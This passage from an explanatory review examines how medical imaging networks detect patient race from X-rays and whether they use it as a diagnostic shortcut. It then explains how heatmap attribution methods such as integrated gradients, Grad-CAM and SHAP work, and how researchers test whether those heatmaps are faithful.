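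A network given the full images from this model of X-ray machine had an AUC of 0.99 with or without the controls for voltage and exposure, so differences in those settings cannot explain most of what networks detect. Burns and colleagues also caution that a network trained on full images may not use the grey-value counts at all.

In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) found evidence that networks use some traces of the imaging process, including the view. Patients who can stand are usually X-rayed from back to front, while those in bed are X-rayed from front to back. If the share of each view differs between racial groups, a network can learn the association even when every patient attends the same hospital. Lotter also altered the contrast and field of view of existing images, and the trained networks' race scores shifted, which is evidence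 that the networks use these properties.

The finding undermines the assumption that imaging at one hospital is independent of race. The pattern could come from differences in age, illness or the department that orders the X-ray, rather than from a direct effect of race on how radiographers take the picture.

Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, tried to make race harder to detect by distorting the images. They rotated X-rays by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size, and applied a fisheye effect. Networks became worse at predicting race, age and sex. This suggests that some of the signal depends on shape, size or position, because these distortions change the geometry of the chest while largely preserving its brightness. The result could also mean that heavily distorted images are harder to learn from.

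Some researchers attribute most of the effect to confounders. *Not So Black and White* (Bachina, Garin and colleagues, 2023) argues that confounders mediate the prediction of race from chest X-rays. *RadDiff* (2026) presents a system that describes in words how two sets of radiology images differ. The paper compares X-rays of White and Asian patients, finds marked differences in how often the images appeared normal, and concludes that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction. That conclusion goes further than the comparison supports, because describing differences between images can identify cues that a network might use but cannot measure how much its performance depends on them.

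Researchers can now explain part of the networks' ability to predict race. The overall distribution of brightness carries some information about race, and the view and image processing influence the predictions. Nobody has shown that these cues are enough to produce an AUC of 0.97. The result of 0.99 on a single model of machine suggests that much of the signal comes from something else, such as the distribution of soft tissue or an unmeasured feature of hospital care. A convincing explanation would have to show that the AUC falls close to 0.5 when patients are alike in the proposed cues. It would also have to account for the results on CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand, which these later studies did not examine.

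### Whether diagnostic networks use race

A network trained to detect disease from X-rays might also learn to detect race and use it as a shortcut. This is the practical concern, since hospitals have little reason to predict race itself.

There was already evidence that such networks make different errors for different groups. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks to recognise X-rays with no sign of disease and measured how often they labelled sick patients as healthy, which is called underdiagnosis. In MIMIC-CXR, the only one of their three collections that recorded race, underdiagnosis was more common for Black and Hispanic patients, as well as for women, patients under 20, and people with Medicaid, the American public insurance for those on low incomes.

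The networks were also less likely to mislabel healthy patients in these groups as sick. They were therefore biased towards labelling these patients healthy, not just less accurate for them.

Reliance on race could cause this pattern, but so could biased labels or other differences between the groups. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so any underdiagnosis by doctors would already be in the training data. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that Black patients in MIMIC-CXR were on average about five years younger than White patients, and that 38% of their X-rays had no finding, compared with 29% for White patients. If younger patients tend to have milder disease, a network could miss disease more often in Black patients without using race.

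Glocker and colleagues tested this by resampling the existing images to create new test sets in which the racial groups were balanced in size and similar in age and disease rates. The disparities shrank but did not disappear. Differences between the groups of patients therefore explain part of the gap, and the rest could come from the labels, unmeasured differences, or the networks' use of race.

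Researchers can also look for race inside the network. Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and fitted a probe to predict race from its internal values. The probe achieved AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86, although nobody had trained the network on race. They concluded that diagnostic networks are likely to use cues about race in their decisions.

Glocker and colleagues disagree that encoding race shows that a model uses it. Suppose, for example, that the final layer of a network receives two values, *x* and *y*, and calculates its disease score as *x* + *y*. Suppose also that *x* is 1 higher and *y* is 1 lower in one racial group than in another. A probe can recover race from *x* − *y*, which differs by 2 between the groups. But the two differences cancel in *x* + *y*, so race has no effect on the disease score. The probe works because it learns its own weights, which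 may be quite different from those the network uses for diagnosis.

A network can encode race without having been trained on X-rays. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a comparison by Glocker's group, in which the internal values of a network trained on ordinary photographs encoded race about as strongly as those of the diagnostic networks. A successful probe may therefore reveal more about the images than about what the network learned during medical training.

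Comparing many networks gives somewhat better evidence. If networks use race as a shortcut, those that encode it more strongly should also treat racial groups more unequally. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* turns this idea into a formal test by measuring the correlation between the two. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* examines networks trained on several diseases and types of image, and finds that they encode race, sex and age throughout. Trafton reports in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that the networks in this study that predicted demographics most accurately also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups.

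This correlation could still have another cause, so the researchers also intervened. They trained some networks to discard demographic information, and the gaps narrowed, as expected if that information had been contributing to the errors. But the gaps also narrowed when they trained networks to improve on the group on which they performed worst, without removing any information. A smaller gap therefore does not prove that the original network had used race. When the researchers tested the corrected networks on images from other hospitals, some again showed large gaps.

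Wang and colleagues got a similar result by training on their distorted images. This reduced the difference in error rates between racial groups by 5.45%, and between men and women by 22.22%. The diagnostic networks also encoded less demographic information. Since the distortions changed much more than the information about race, the experiment cannot show which change narrowed the gaps.

The risk may be greater for *foundation models*, which developers train on very large datasets so that others can adapt them to many tasks. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, three experienced radiologists judged the race, sex and age of patients from 480 chest X-rays. A probe on a foundation model did better.

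Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, compared a different foundation model with a network trained only to detect disease. They tested whether the internal values that mainly separated sick patients from healthy ones also differed by sex or race. Ten of twelve comparisons showed a significant difference in the foundation model, compared with four of twelve in the disease network. Disease detectors built on the foundation model performed 10.7% to 11.6% worse at detecting fluid around the lungs for Black patients than the average across groups. The foundation model had both the stronger encoding of sex and race and the larger disparities, which is suspicious, but the two models differed in many other respects, including their training data.

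Removing parts of the image is a direct way to reduce a network's encoding of race. Sutariya and Petersen trained networks to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR using whole images, images cropped to a rectangle around the lungs, or images with everything masked except the lungs and a margin around them. They then probed each network for race and repeated the tests on CheXpert.

| Images given to the network | Race AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Race AUC, CheXpert | Diagnosis AUC, CheXpert |
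|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Cropped around the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Masked outside the lungs | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 |

Even with whole images, race was much harder to recover than in the preprint by Banerjee and colleagues, where the AUCs were 0.80 to 0.86. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal views, kept one image per patient, and randomly rotated and flipped the images during training. They also balanced their MIMIC-CXR test set by disease and race, and included Hispanic patients as a fourth group. Any of these choices could have made race harder to recover, and the experiment does not separate their effects. But it shows that a network can diagnose disease with an AUC of 0.764 on MIMIC-CXR while encoding race only weakly.

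Masking reduced the encoding of race most on CheXpert but made diagnosis worse, perhaps because it removed useful context or because the edges of the mask interfered. Cropping barely worsened diagnosis, but it reduced the encoding only on CheXpert. Its effect on racial differences in diagnosis was small and inconsistent, as the average difference in AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 on CheXpert and rose from 0.033 to 0.035 on MIMIC-CXR. Sutariya and Petersen regard cropping as an effective way to reduce racial shortcut learning, but their probe measured encoding rather than its effect on diagnosis.

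## Computing a heatmap of influential pixels

A heatmap describes one prediction for one image, unlike the ablations in the race studies, which measured performance over thousands of X-rays. Its scores come from an *attribution method*, which divides a prediction among the parts of the input. Two methods can produce different maps for the same prediction, even if neither contains a mistake, because they define influence differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every such method rests on assumptions, which researchers should report along with the map.

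Let *f(x)* be the network's score for one answer, such as "male", and let *xᵢ* be the brightness of pixel *i*.

### Plain gradients

The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes as pixel *i* gets brighter. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, *f(x) = w · x + b*, where the size of a pixel's weight indicates its importance. A linear function approximates a nonlinear network for images very close to the one in question, and that function's weights are the gradients. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust the parameters, gives the gradients for all pixels. Simonyan and colleagues mapped the gradients' absolute values, taking the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel.

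A gradient heatmap shows which pixels would affect the score most if changed slightly, and these are not necessarily the pixels that produced the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that equals *x* up to 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 only because *x* is large. Networks often flatten out like this when the evidence is strong, so plain gradients can miss the features behind a confident prediction.

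The user also has to choose which output to explain. Many networks convert raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so the probability of "cat" can rise because the score for "dog" falls. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw scores for this reason. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog where the gradients for "cat" highlight both animals.

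### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with the flattening by comparing the image with a *baseline* *x′*, an image meant to contain no relevant information, such as a black picture. Their method, integrated gradients, blends the baseline gradually into the real image and averages each pixel's gradient along the way. It then multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in brightness:

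IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). A computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and each step needs its own backward pass.

For *f = x₁ × x₂* at the point (2, 3), with (0, 0) as the baseline, the blended inputs are (2α, 3α). The gradient for *x₁* is *x₂*, or 3α, which averages 1.5 as α goes from 0 to 1, so *x₁* receives 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for *x₂* is *x₁*, or 2α, which averages 1, so *x₂* receives 3 × 1 = 3. The two attributions add up to 6, which is the output at (2, 3) minus the output at the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for any baseline, so users can check the sum and use more steps if it is far from the difference in outputs.

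The split between the inputs depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (2, 0), only *x₂* changes along the path, so *x₁* receives 0 and *x₂* receives all 6. Both splits are correct, but they explain the change in output from different baselines.

### A dark region on an X-ray

This choice matters in medical images because dark areas can be a sign of disease. For example, the trapped air in a pneumothorax looks dark on an X-ray. Suppose a model's score is *f = 1 − x*, where *x* is the brightness of a patch of the chest, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If one patient's patch has a brightness of 0.1, the score is 0.9. The gradient is always −1, so integrated gradients gives the patch an attribution of −(0.1 − x′), where x′ is the patch's brightness in the baseline image.

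| Baseline | Brightness of the patch | Baseline's score | Attribution to the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |
| White image | 1 | 0 | +0.9 |
| Healthy version of the same chest | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.5 |

With a black baseline, the patch appears to count slightly against the prediction, even though its darkness is the only thing the model responds to. A completely black patch would receive zero credit. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the baseline's own score is near zero, which would rule out the black image here. With a real network, a black baseline might pass that check, since an all-black image contains no chest, but dark pixels would still receive little credit because they barely differ from the baseline.

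The same problem affects retinal photographs, which usually have a black surround. If a network used the shape of that surround as a shortcut, integrated gradients with a black baseline could not highlight the black pixels.

Other baselines also have drawbacks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) explains that a blurred copy of the image favours fine detail, because smooth areas hardly change when blurred, and that random noise will match some pixels by chance. Kapishnikov and colleagues combined a black and a white baseline, so that a pixel's distances from the two always add up to 1. In their photograph of a black beetle, the black baseline alone highlighted the bright background and missed the centre of the insect. *Expected gradients*, from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), uses many training images as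 baselines and averages the results, so no single brightness is automatically unimportant.

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* that a medical baseline should be a plausible healthy image that closely resembles the patient's own. They generated such images and measured how much of the attribution fell outside the marked area of disease. On chest X-rays, the share fell only modestly, from 92% with a black baseline to 90% with white, 87% with a blurred copy and 85% with their best healthy images.

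This approach is harder to apply when experts cannot see the signal. For a network that predicts sex from a retinal image, the equivalent baseline would be the same image altered to look like a retina from the other sex. To make that image, a generator would already have to reproduce the feature the investigator is trying to find.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works with the network's internal patterns instead of individual pixels. A *convolutional network* slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a *channel*, a grid of numbers that records how strongly its pattern appears at each position. Later layers combine simple patterns, such as edges, into more complex ones. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute the map in four steps:

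1. Choose an output and a layer, usually the last convolutional one. Find the gradient of the score with respect to every number in each channel *Aₖ*.
2. Average the gradients over all *Z* positions in the channel to get its weight: wₖ = (1/Z) × Σₚ ∂f/∂Aₖ(p).
3. At each position *p*, add up the weighted channels and replace any negative total with zero: L(p) = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ(p)).
4. Enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image and lay it over the picture.

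Suppose there are two channels, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Where their values are 4 and 5, the weighted sum is 2 − 1 = 1, and the map shows a positive value. Where they are 1 and 5, the sum is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the map shows zero.

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative totals because the positions that have them probably belong to other classes. This makes sense for a photograph with several objects. But if a network has a single output for "male", the negative totals are its evidence for "female", and the user has to repeat the calculation with the sign of the score reversed to see them.

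The method needs only one partial backward pass, but the map is coarse. In VGG, a widely used network, the last convolutional layers have a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers a 16 by 16 pixel square of a 224 by 224 image. On a retinal photograph, the map might pick out the optic disc but could not separate a thin vessel from the tissue beside it. Smoothly enlarging the map makes it look more detailed than it is.

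Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from these layers were less specific to the chosen class. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later variant, Layer-CAM, which gives each position its own weight instead of averaging over the channel. This produces usable maps from earlier layers but takes more computation.

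### Covering parts of the image

Perturbation methods change the image and run the network again, so they don't need access to its internal values. The simplest is *occlusion*, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). It covers one patch of the image at a time, with grey or another fill, and records how much the score falls. Smaller patches give a finer map but need more runs, and they may remove too little to affect the score.

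Occlusion ignores interactions between patches. For *f = x₁ × x₂* at (2, 3), setting either input to zero reduces the output from 6 to 0, so each input receives a score of 6 and the total is 12, twice the actual output. For the redundant cues in the ablation example, min(1, *a* + *b*), both cues receive 0, so the total is too low.

LIME and SHAP cover several regions at a time. LIME first divides the image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels. It creates many copies with random superpixels covered, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model to the results:

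g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

Here *zᵢ* is 1 if superpixel *i* is visible and 0 if it is covered. The fit gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and the coefficients φᵢ become the heatmap. The map depends on how the user draws the superpixels, fills the covered ones and weights the copies. A linear model also cannot reproduce an interaction exactly. For example, suppose *x₁ × x₂* is 6 for the full input. A linear model fitted with equal weights to the four possible masks gives each input a coefficient of 3 but predicts 4.5 for the full input.

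SHAP uses the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let *v(S)* be the network's score when only the regions in the set *S* are visible. With *d* regions, the attribution to region *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*. This is the region's average contribution when the regions appear one by one in random order. For *x₁ × x₂*, whichever input appears first adds 0 and the other adds 6, so each averages 3. An exact answer needs 2ᵈ runs, more than a million for 20 regions, so in practice programs sample the sets.

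The methods give these results on the two small examples, with zero as the baseline or filling:

| Method | x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3) | min(1, a + b) at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 and 3 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Occlusion | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
| SHAP | 3 and 3 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Integrated gradients and SHAP can assign credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on min(*x₁*, *x₂*) at (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to *x₁*, which is the smaller input all along the path, while the Shapley value gives each input half. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

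The methods also differ in what the user must choose, how fine the map is and how long it takes to compute. For every method, the user must choose which model output to explain, in addition to the choices listed here.

| Method | Question | User's choices | Finest detail | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Which pixels would affect the score most if they changed slightly? | None | One pixel | One backward pass |
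| Integrated gradients | How much of the difference from the baseline comes from each pixel? | Baseline, number of steps | One pixel | 20 to 300 backward passes |
| Grad-CAM | Where are the patterns that raise the score? | Layer | One cell of the layer's grid | One partial backward pass |
| Occlusion | How far does the score fall without this patch? | Patch size, filling | One patch | One run per patch |
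| LIME | Which regions best predict the scores of partly covered copies? | Regions, filling, weights, number of copies | One region | One run per copy |
| SHAP | What does each region add on average, over all orders? | Regions, filling, number of samples | One region | Up to 2ᵈ runs |

### Searching for the smallest sufficient region

Some newer methods look for a small part of the image that is enough to preserve the prediction. *Med-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2026) trains a small network from scratch for each image, which takes a few seconds. The network outputs a mask *m* with values close to 0 or 1, and the masked image is *m* × *x*, where *x* is the original image. Training rewards masks that are small and smooth and that keep the classifier's prediction and internal values close to those for the full image. It also requires the prediction to hold when random content replaces the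 hidden area.

The user no longer has to choose a patch size or grid, but must decide how much weight to give a small mask relative to a close match. Suhail and colleagues set the weights for matching, smallness and robustness to 10:100:10 for microscope images of breast tissue and 10:150:20 for photographs of skin. The masks have sharp edges, unlike the blurred areas of Grad-CAM.

Masking raised the classifier's average confidence from 85% to 96% on the breast images and from 75% to 93% on the skin images. Suhail and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it also means the masked images did not reproduce the original predictions exactly. The hidden areas may have contained evidence against the diagnosis, or the mask's outline may have added evidence for it.

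More than one region may be sufficient for a prediction. If the output is min(1, *a* + *b*), a search for the smallest mask would return one cue and leave out the other. Networks could predict race fairly well from most single squares of a chest X-ray, so a compact mask could wrongly suggest that the signal is in one place.

### Vision transformers

A *vision transformer* cuts the image into square patches and converts each into a list of numbers. In every layer, *attention weights* set how much each patch draws on the others. Integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and SHAP work as before, but for Grad-CAM the user must also arrange the patches' internal values back into a grid.

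The model's attention weights can serve as a heatmap. *Attention rollout* combines them across layers by multiplying the matrices (A + I)/2, where *A* holds one layer's weights and the identity matrix *I* represents the information that each patch carries forward unchanged. One drawback is that the heatmap is the same whichever output the user wants to explain. Sarpong and Commey also cite evidence that different attention weights can produce nearly identical predictions. Relevance propagation instead starts from the score for one class and passes it backwards through all parts of the network, keeping the total constant at each layer.

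### What a heatmap leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate heatmap would show only where the influential pixels are. Suppose a region has two pixels, with brightness 1 and 3. One network measures brightness by adding them, and another measures contrast by squaring their difference. Both networks output 4, or 0 if black covers the region, so occlusion gives the region a score of 4 for both.

Integrated gradients for single pixels would differ between the two networks, with attributions of 1 and 3 for the brightness network and −2 and 6 for the contrast network. But someone who did not already know the formulas would have to guess from these numbers which property each network computes, and a real image would give them many thousands of numbers to interpret.

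Sundararajan and colleagues made such a guess about a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. Using a black baseline, they found positive attributions around the edges of lesions and negative ones inside, and concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. Another possibility is that the network was responding to the darkness of the interior. No pixel is darker than a black baseline, so a negative attribution means that brightening the pixel lowered the score on average along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not show how features interact or what logic the network follows.

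Some properties have no specific location in an image. If a network responded only to the average brightness of the whole picture, every pixel would have the same gradient, and the heatmap would be uniform. This could be one reason doctors found nearly all of the heatmaps for body mass index non-specific, though a weak signal or a poor map could also explain this finding.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, distinguishes finding which pixels matter from testing whether a model's behaviour correlates with a concept doctors can name, such as the spiky edge of a lung nodule. Such concepts often describe relations between pixels. The width of a blood vessel, for example, is the distance between its two edges. A heatmap could highlight both edges whether the network used the distance between them, their sharpness or their contrast with the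 surrounding tissue.

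## Testing whether a heatmap is faithful

A heatmap is *faithful* to the extent that it matches what the network computes, and *plausible* to the extent that it highlights what an expert would expect. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by the patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap highlighting this information would score badly against an outline of the tumour, but it would correctly show how the flawed classifier works.

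Researchers test a heatmap indirectly, by changing the network or the images in a known way and checking whether the map responds as it should. They cannot check the map against a correct answer because nobody has a list of the pixels that a trained network relies on.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when someone erases the learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, based two tests on this idea. The weight test works as follows:

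1. Compute the map for a trained network.
2. Replace the parameters (weights) of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map for the same image again.
3. Do the same for each earlier layer in turn, until the network retains nothing it learned.
4. Measure how closely each new map resembles the original.

In the label test, the researcher shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a second network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network cannot have learned any real relationship between images and labels, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

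Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. *Guided Backpropagation*, a version of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced maps that barely changed when every weight was randomized. They looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects in a picture without using a trained network. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies this map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

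Integrated gradients had a mixed result. After randomisation, the bird in a photograph was still recognisable, but the positive and negative attributions were scrambled. With a black baseline, black pixels get zero attribution whatever the weights are, so even with random weights the map is empty in the dark areas and keeps the shape of the picture. On a retinal photograph, such a map would show a circle against an empty background even if the network had learned nothing.

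*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) repeated the weight test on chest X-rays, using 10,675 images for pneumothorax and 14,863 for pneumonia. Of the eight methods tested, five failed on the pneumothorax images and two on the pneumonia images. The table compares the results for six of the eight with the earlier results on everyday images.

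| Method | Everyday images (2018) | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Failed | Failed |
| Grad-CAM | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| XRAI | Not tested | Failed | Failed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Failed | Passed | Passed |

The results conflict partly because the studies defined a pass differently. Arun and colleagues passed a method only if randomising all the model's weights changed its map more than switching to a different X-ray did. Plain gradients look like scattered noise, so their maps for different patients may already have little in common, which would make this standard hard to meet. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the way the weights are randomised also matters. It found that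 all the methods it tested responded to randomisation if they left the gradients unmodified during the backward pass.

Grad-CAM has the most consistent record. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, ran the weight test on a convolutional network and a vision transformer. After they randomized the last layer's weights, the correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps was 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer.

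A heatmap can pass the weight test without being faithful, because even a map that ranked pixels in the reverse order of their importance to the model would change when the weights did.

### Training the network again

A researcher can also train several networks on the same data, each from a different random start, and compare their heatmaps. Arun and colleagues compared the maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common. For two networks of the same design trained to detect pneumothorax, the index ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, to 0.64 for XRAI. Two networks trained to outline the pneumothorax produced outlines with an index of 0.98.

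Low similarity does not prove that either map is unfaithful. If an image contains redundant cues, as X-rays seem to for race, two networks may learn to use different cues, and their maps would then differ even if both were faithful. But a scientist who wants to know where a signal lies should not rely on a single network's map, because another network's map might highlight a different region.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

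A faithful map should rank the parts of an image by their effect on the prediction. In the deletion test, a researcher removes the highest-ranked pixels or patches first, runs the network after each step, and plots its score. A smaller area under the curve is better because it means the score fell quickly. The insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a larger area is better.

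Suppose four patches contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to a score of 1. Deleting them in that order takes the score from 1 to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The area under the curve of score against fraction of patches deleted is then 0.375. The reverse order gives 0.625, and random orders average 0.5.

These tests run the original network on the altered images, unlike Hooker and colleagues' remove-and-retrain test, so the result can depend on what replaces the removed parts. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured this effect in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, using a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They removed patches in steps of 5%. In some runs, they replaced the patches with a value darker or brighter than anything in the scans. In others, they used *attention masking*, which stops the transformer from drawing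 on the removed patches.

| Order of deletion | Black filling | White filling | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout weights each layer's attention by its gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients over positions. All three maps clearly beat a random order with attention masking, but none did noticeably better than random with black filling, probably because the black patches disrupted the network wherever they were. Someone who had tried only black filling might have rejected maps that contained real information about the network. The network was only moderately accurate, with an average AUC of 0.73, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for more accurate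 networks.

Geiger and colleagues distrust deletion tests on medical images for a related reason. They took a heatmap and erased everything outside the area that experts had marked as diseased. The edited map should have scored well if the test favored heatmaps that highlight disease, but it did not score well on any of their datasets. Replacing pixels may have distorted the subtle patterns the classifier detects, or the classifier may have been using evidence outside the marked area. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

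Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, applied a similar test to *vision-language models*, which answer written questions about an image. They covered each of 256 patches of a chest X-ray in turn, recorded how far the model's preference for its answer shifted, and correlated these shifts with the model's attention map. For three versions of MedGemma, a medical model, the correlations were between −0.17 and −0.05, and on a second dataset they were about 0.06. The attention maps therefore gave almost no information about which patches mattered, and integrated gradients did no better.

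Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time without the image, so it barely used the X-ray and there was little for its map to explain. Covering single patches is also an imperfect standard, because it misses redundant cues. Still, *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested 11 existing methods on its own benchmark and found none that was consistently faithful. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, which are popular for ordinary classifiers, performed poorly.

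### Planting a known cue

Researchers can create a known right answer to check a heatmap against by adding an artificial cue to the training images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this with hand X-rays, which networks use to estimate a child's stage of development. They pasted a hospital tag onto the images of children before puberty. In other experiments, they added a striped pattern or blurred the background.

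To confirm that the network relied on the cue, they first added it to images that the network had placed in other groups. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% of these images switched to the pre-puberty group, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for any cue. They then compared the heatmaps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The table gives the structural similarity between the two.

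| Method | Network that uses the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the network did not. A user who saw a highlighted tag could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the background blur, even though the researchers knew to look for it.

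Cues that the user does not suspect are harder to detect. A user who does not suspect a tag may look only at images without it, where no map can highlight it. On these images, the maps from spurious and normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, which Adebayo and colleagues class as weak. The maps therefore differed, but the differences did not point to a tag, and in practice a user has no normal network for comparison. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may help to detect unknown cues.

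The 2022 study also showed 200 people explanations of a dog-breed classifier. About half of them had trained a model before. People who were not warned about possible spurious cues did not conclusively reject the faulty networks, whichever type of explanation they saw. Even people who were warned did not reject them when shown SmoothGrad heatmaps. In practice, heatmaps are best used to check whether a model relies on a specific, visible cue that someone already suspects, on images that contain that cue.

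The absence of a cue can also affect a model's prediction. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network was trained on sheep pictures with a red square in the corner, and it then often mistook sheep for cows when the square was missing. Grad-CAM could not reveal the reason, because the test image contained no square to highlight. It could fail in the same way if a network had learned to associate pneumothorax with chest drains and missed the disease in a patient without one.

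Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested the false alarms more directly. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same pictures. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful cue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third it did not appear at all. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where it was uninformative.

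They then applied five methods, including integrated gradients and a form of SHAP, and calculated the ratio of the average attribution inside the watermarked area to the average over the whole picture. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been a useful cue in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, much as those from Guided Backpropagation had in 2018.

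Watermarks had some effect even on the networks trained without them. Their AUC fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.87 when half had watermarks, so some of their attribution to the watermark may have been faithful. The study also ignored the sign of the attributions and did not test Grad-CAM or occlusion. Still, the attributions were similar across the three kinds of network, which makes it hard to justify the common practice of treating a bright artefact on one map as proof that the network learned a shortcut.

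### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Most medical evaluations compare heatmaps with outlines drawn by doctors. In the best-known benchmark, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues tested seven methods on ten chest X-ray findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others marked the same images to measure how well people agree on this task.

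Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its *hit rate*, the share of cases in which the hottest point fell inside the reference outline, was on average 29% lower than the radiologists'. The gap was widest for lung lesions, and maps were worse for small or irregularly shaped findings. The networks detected support devices such as tubes with an AUC of 0.97, yet the hottest point fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* presented the study as evidence that heatmaps may not be ready for clinical use. The researchers could not tell whether the poor results came from the maps or the networks.

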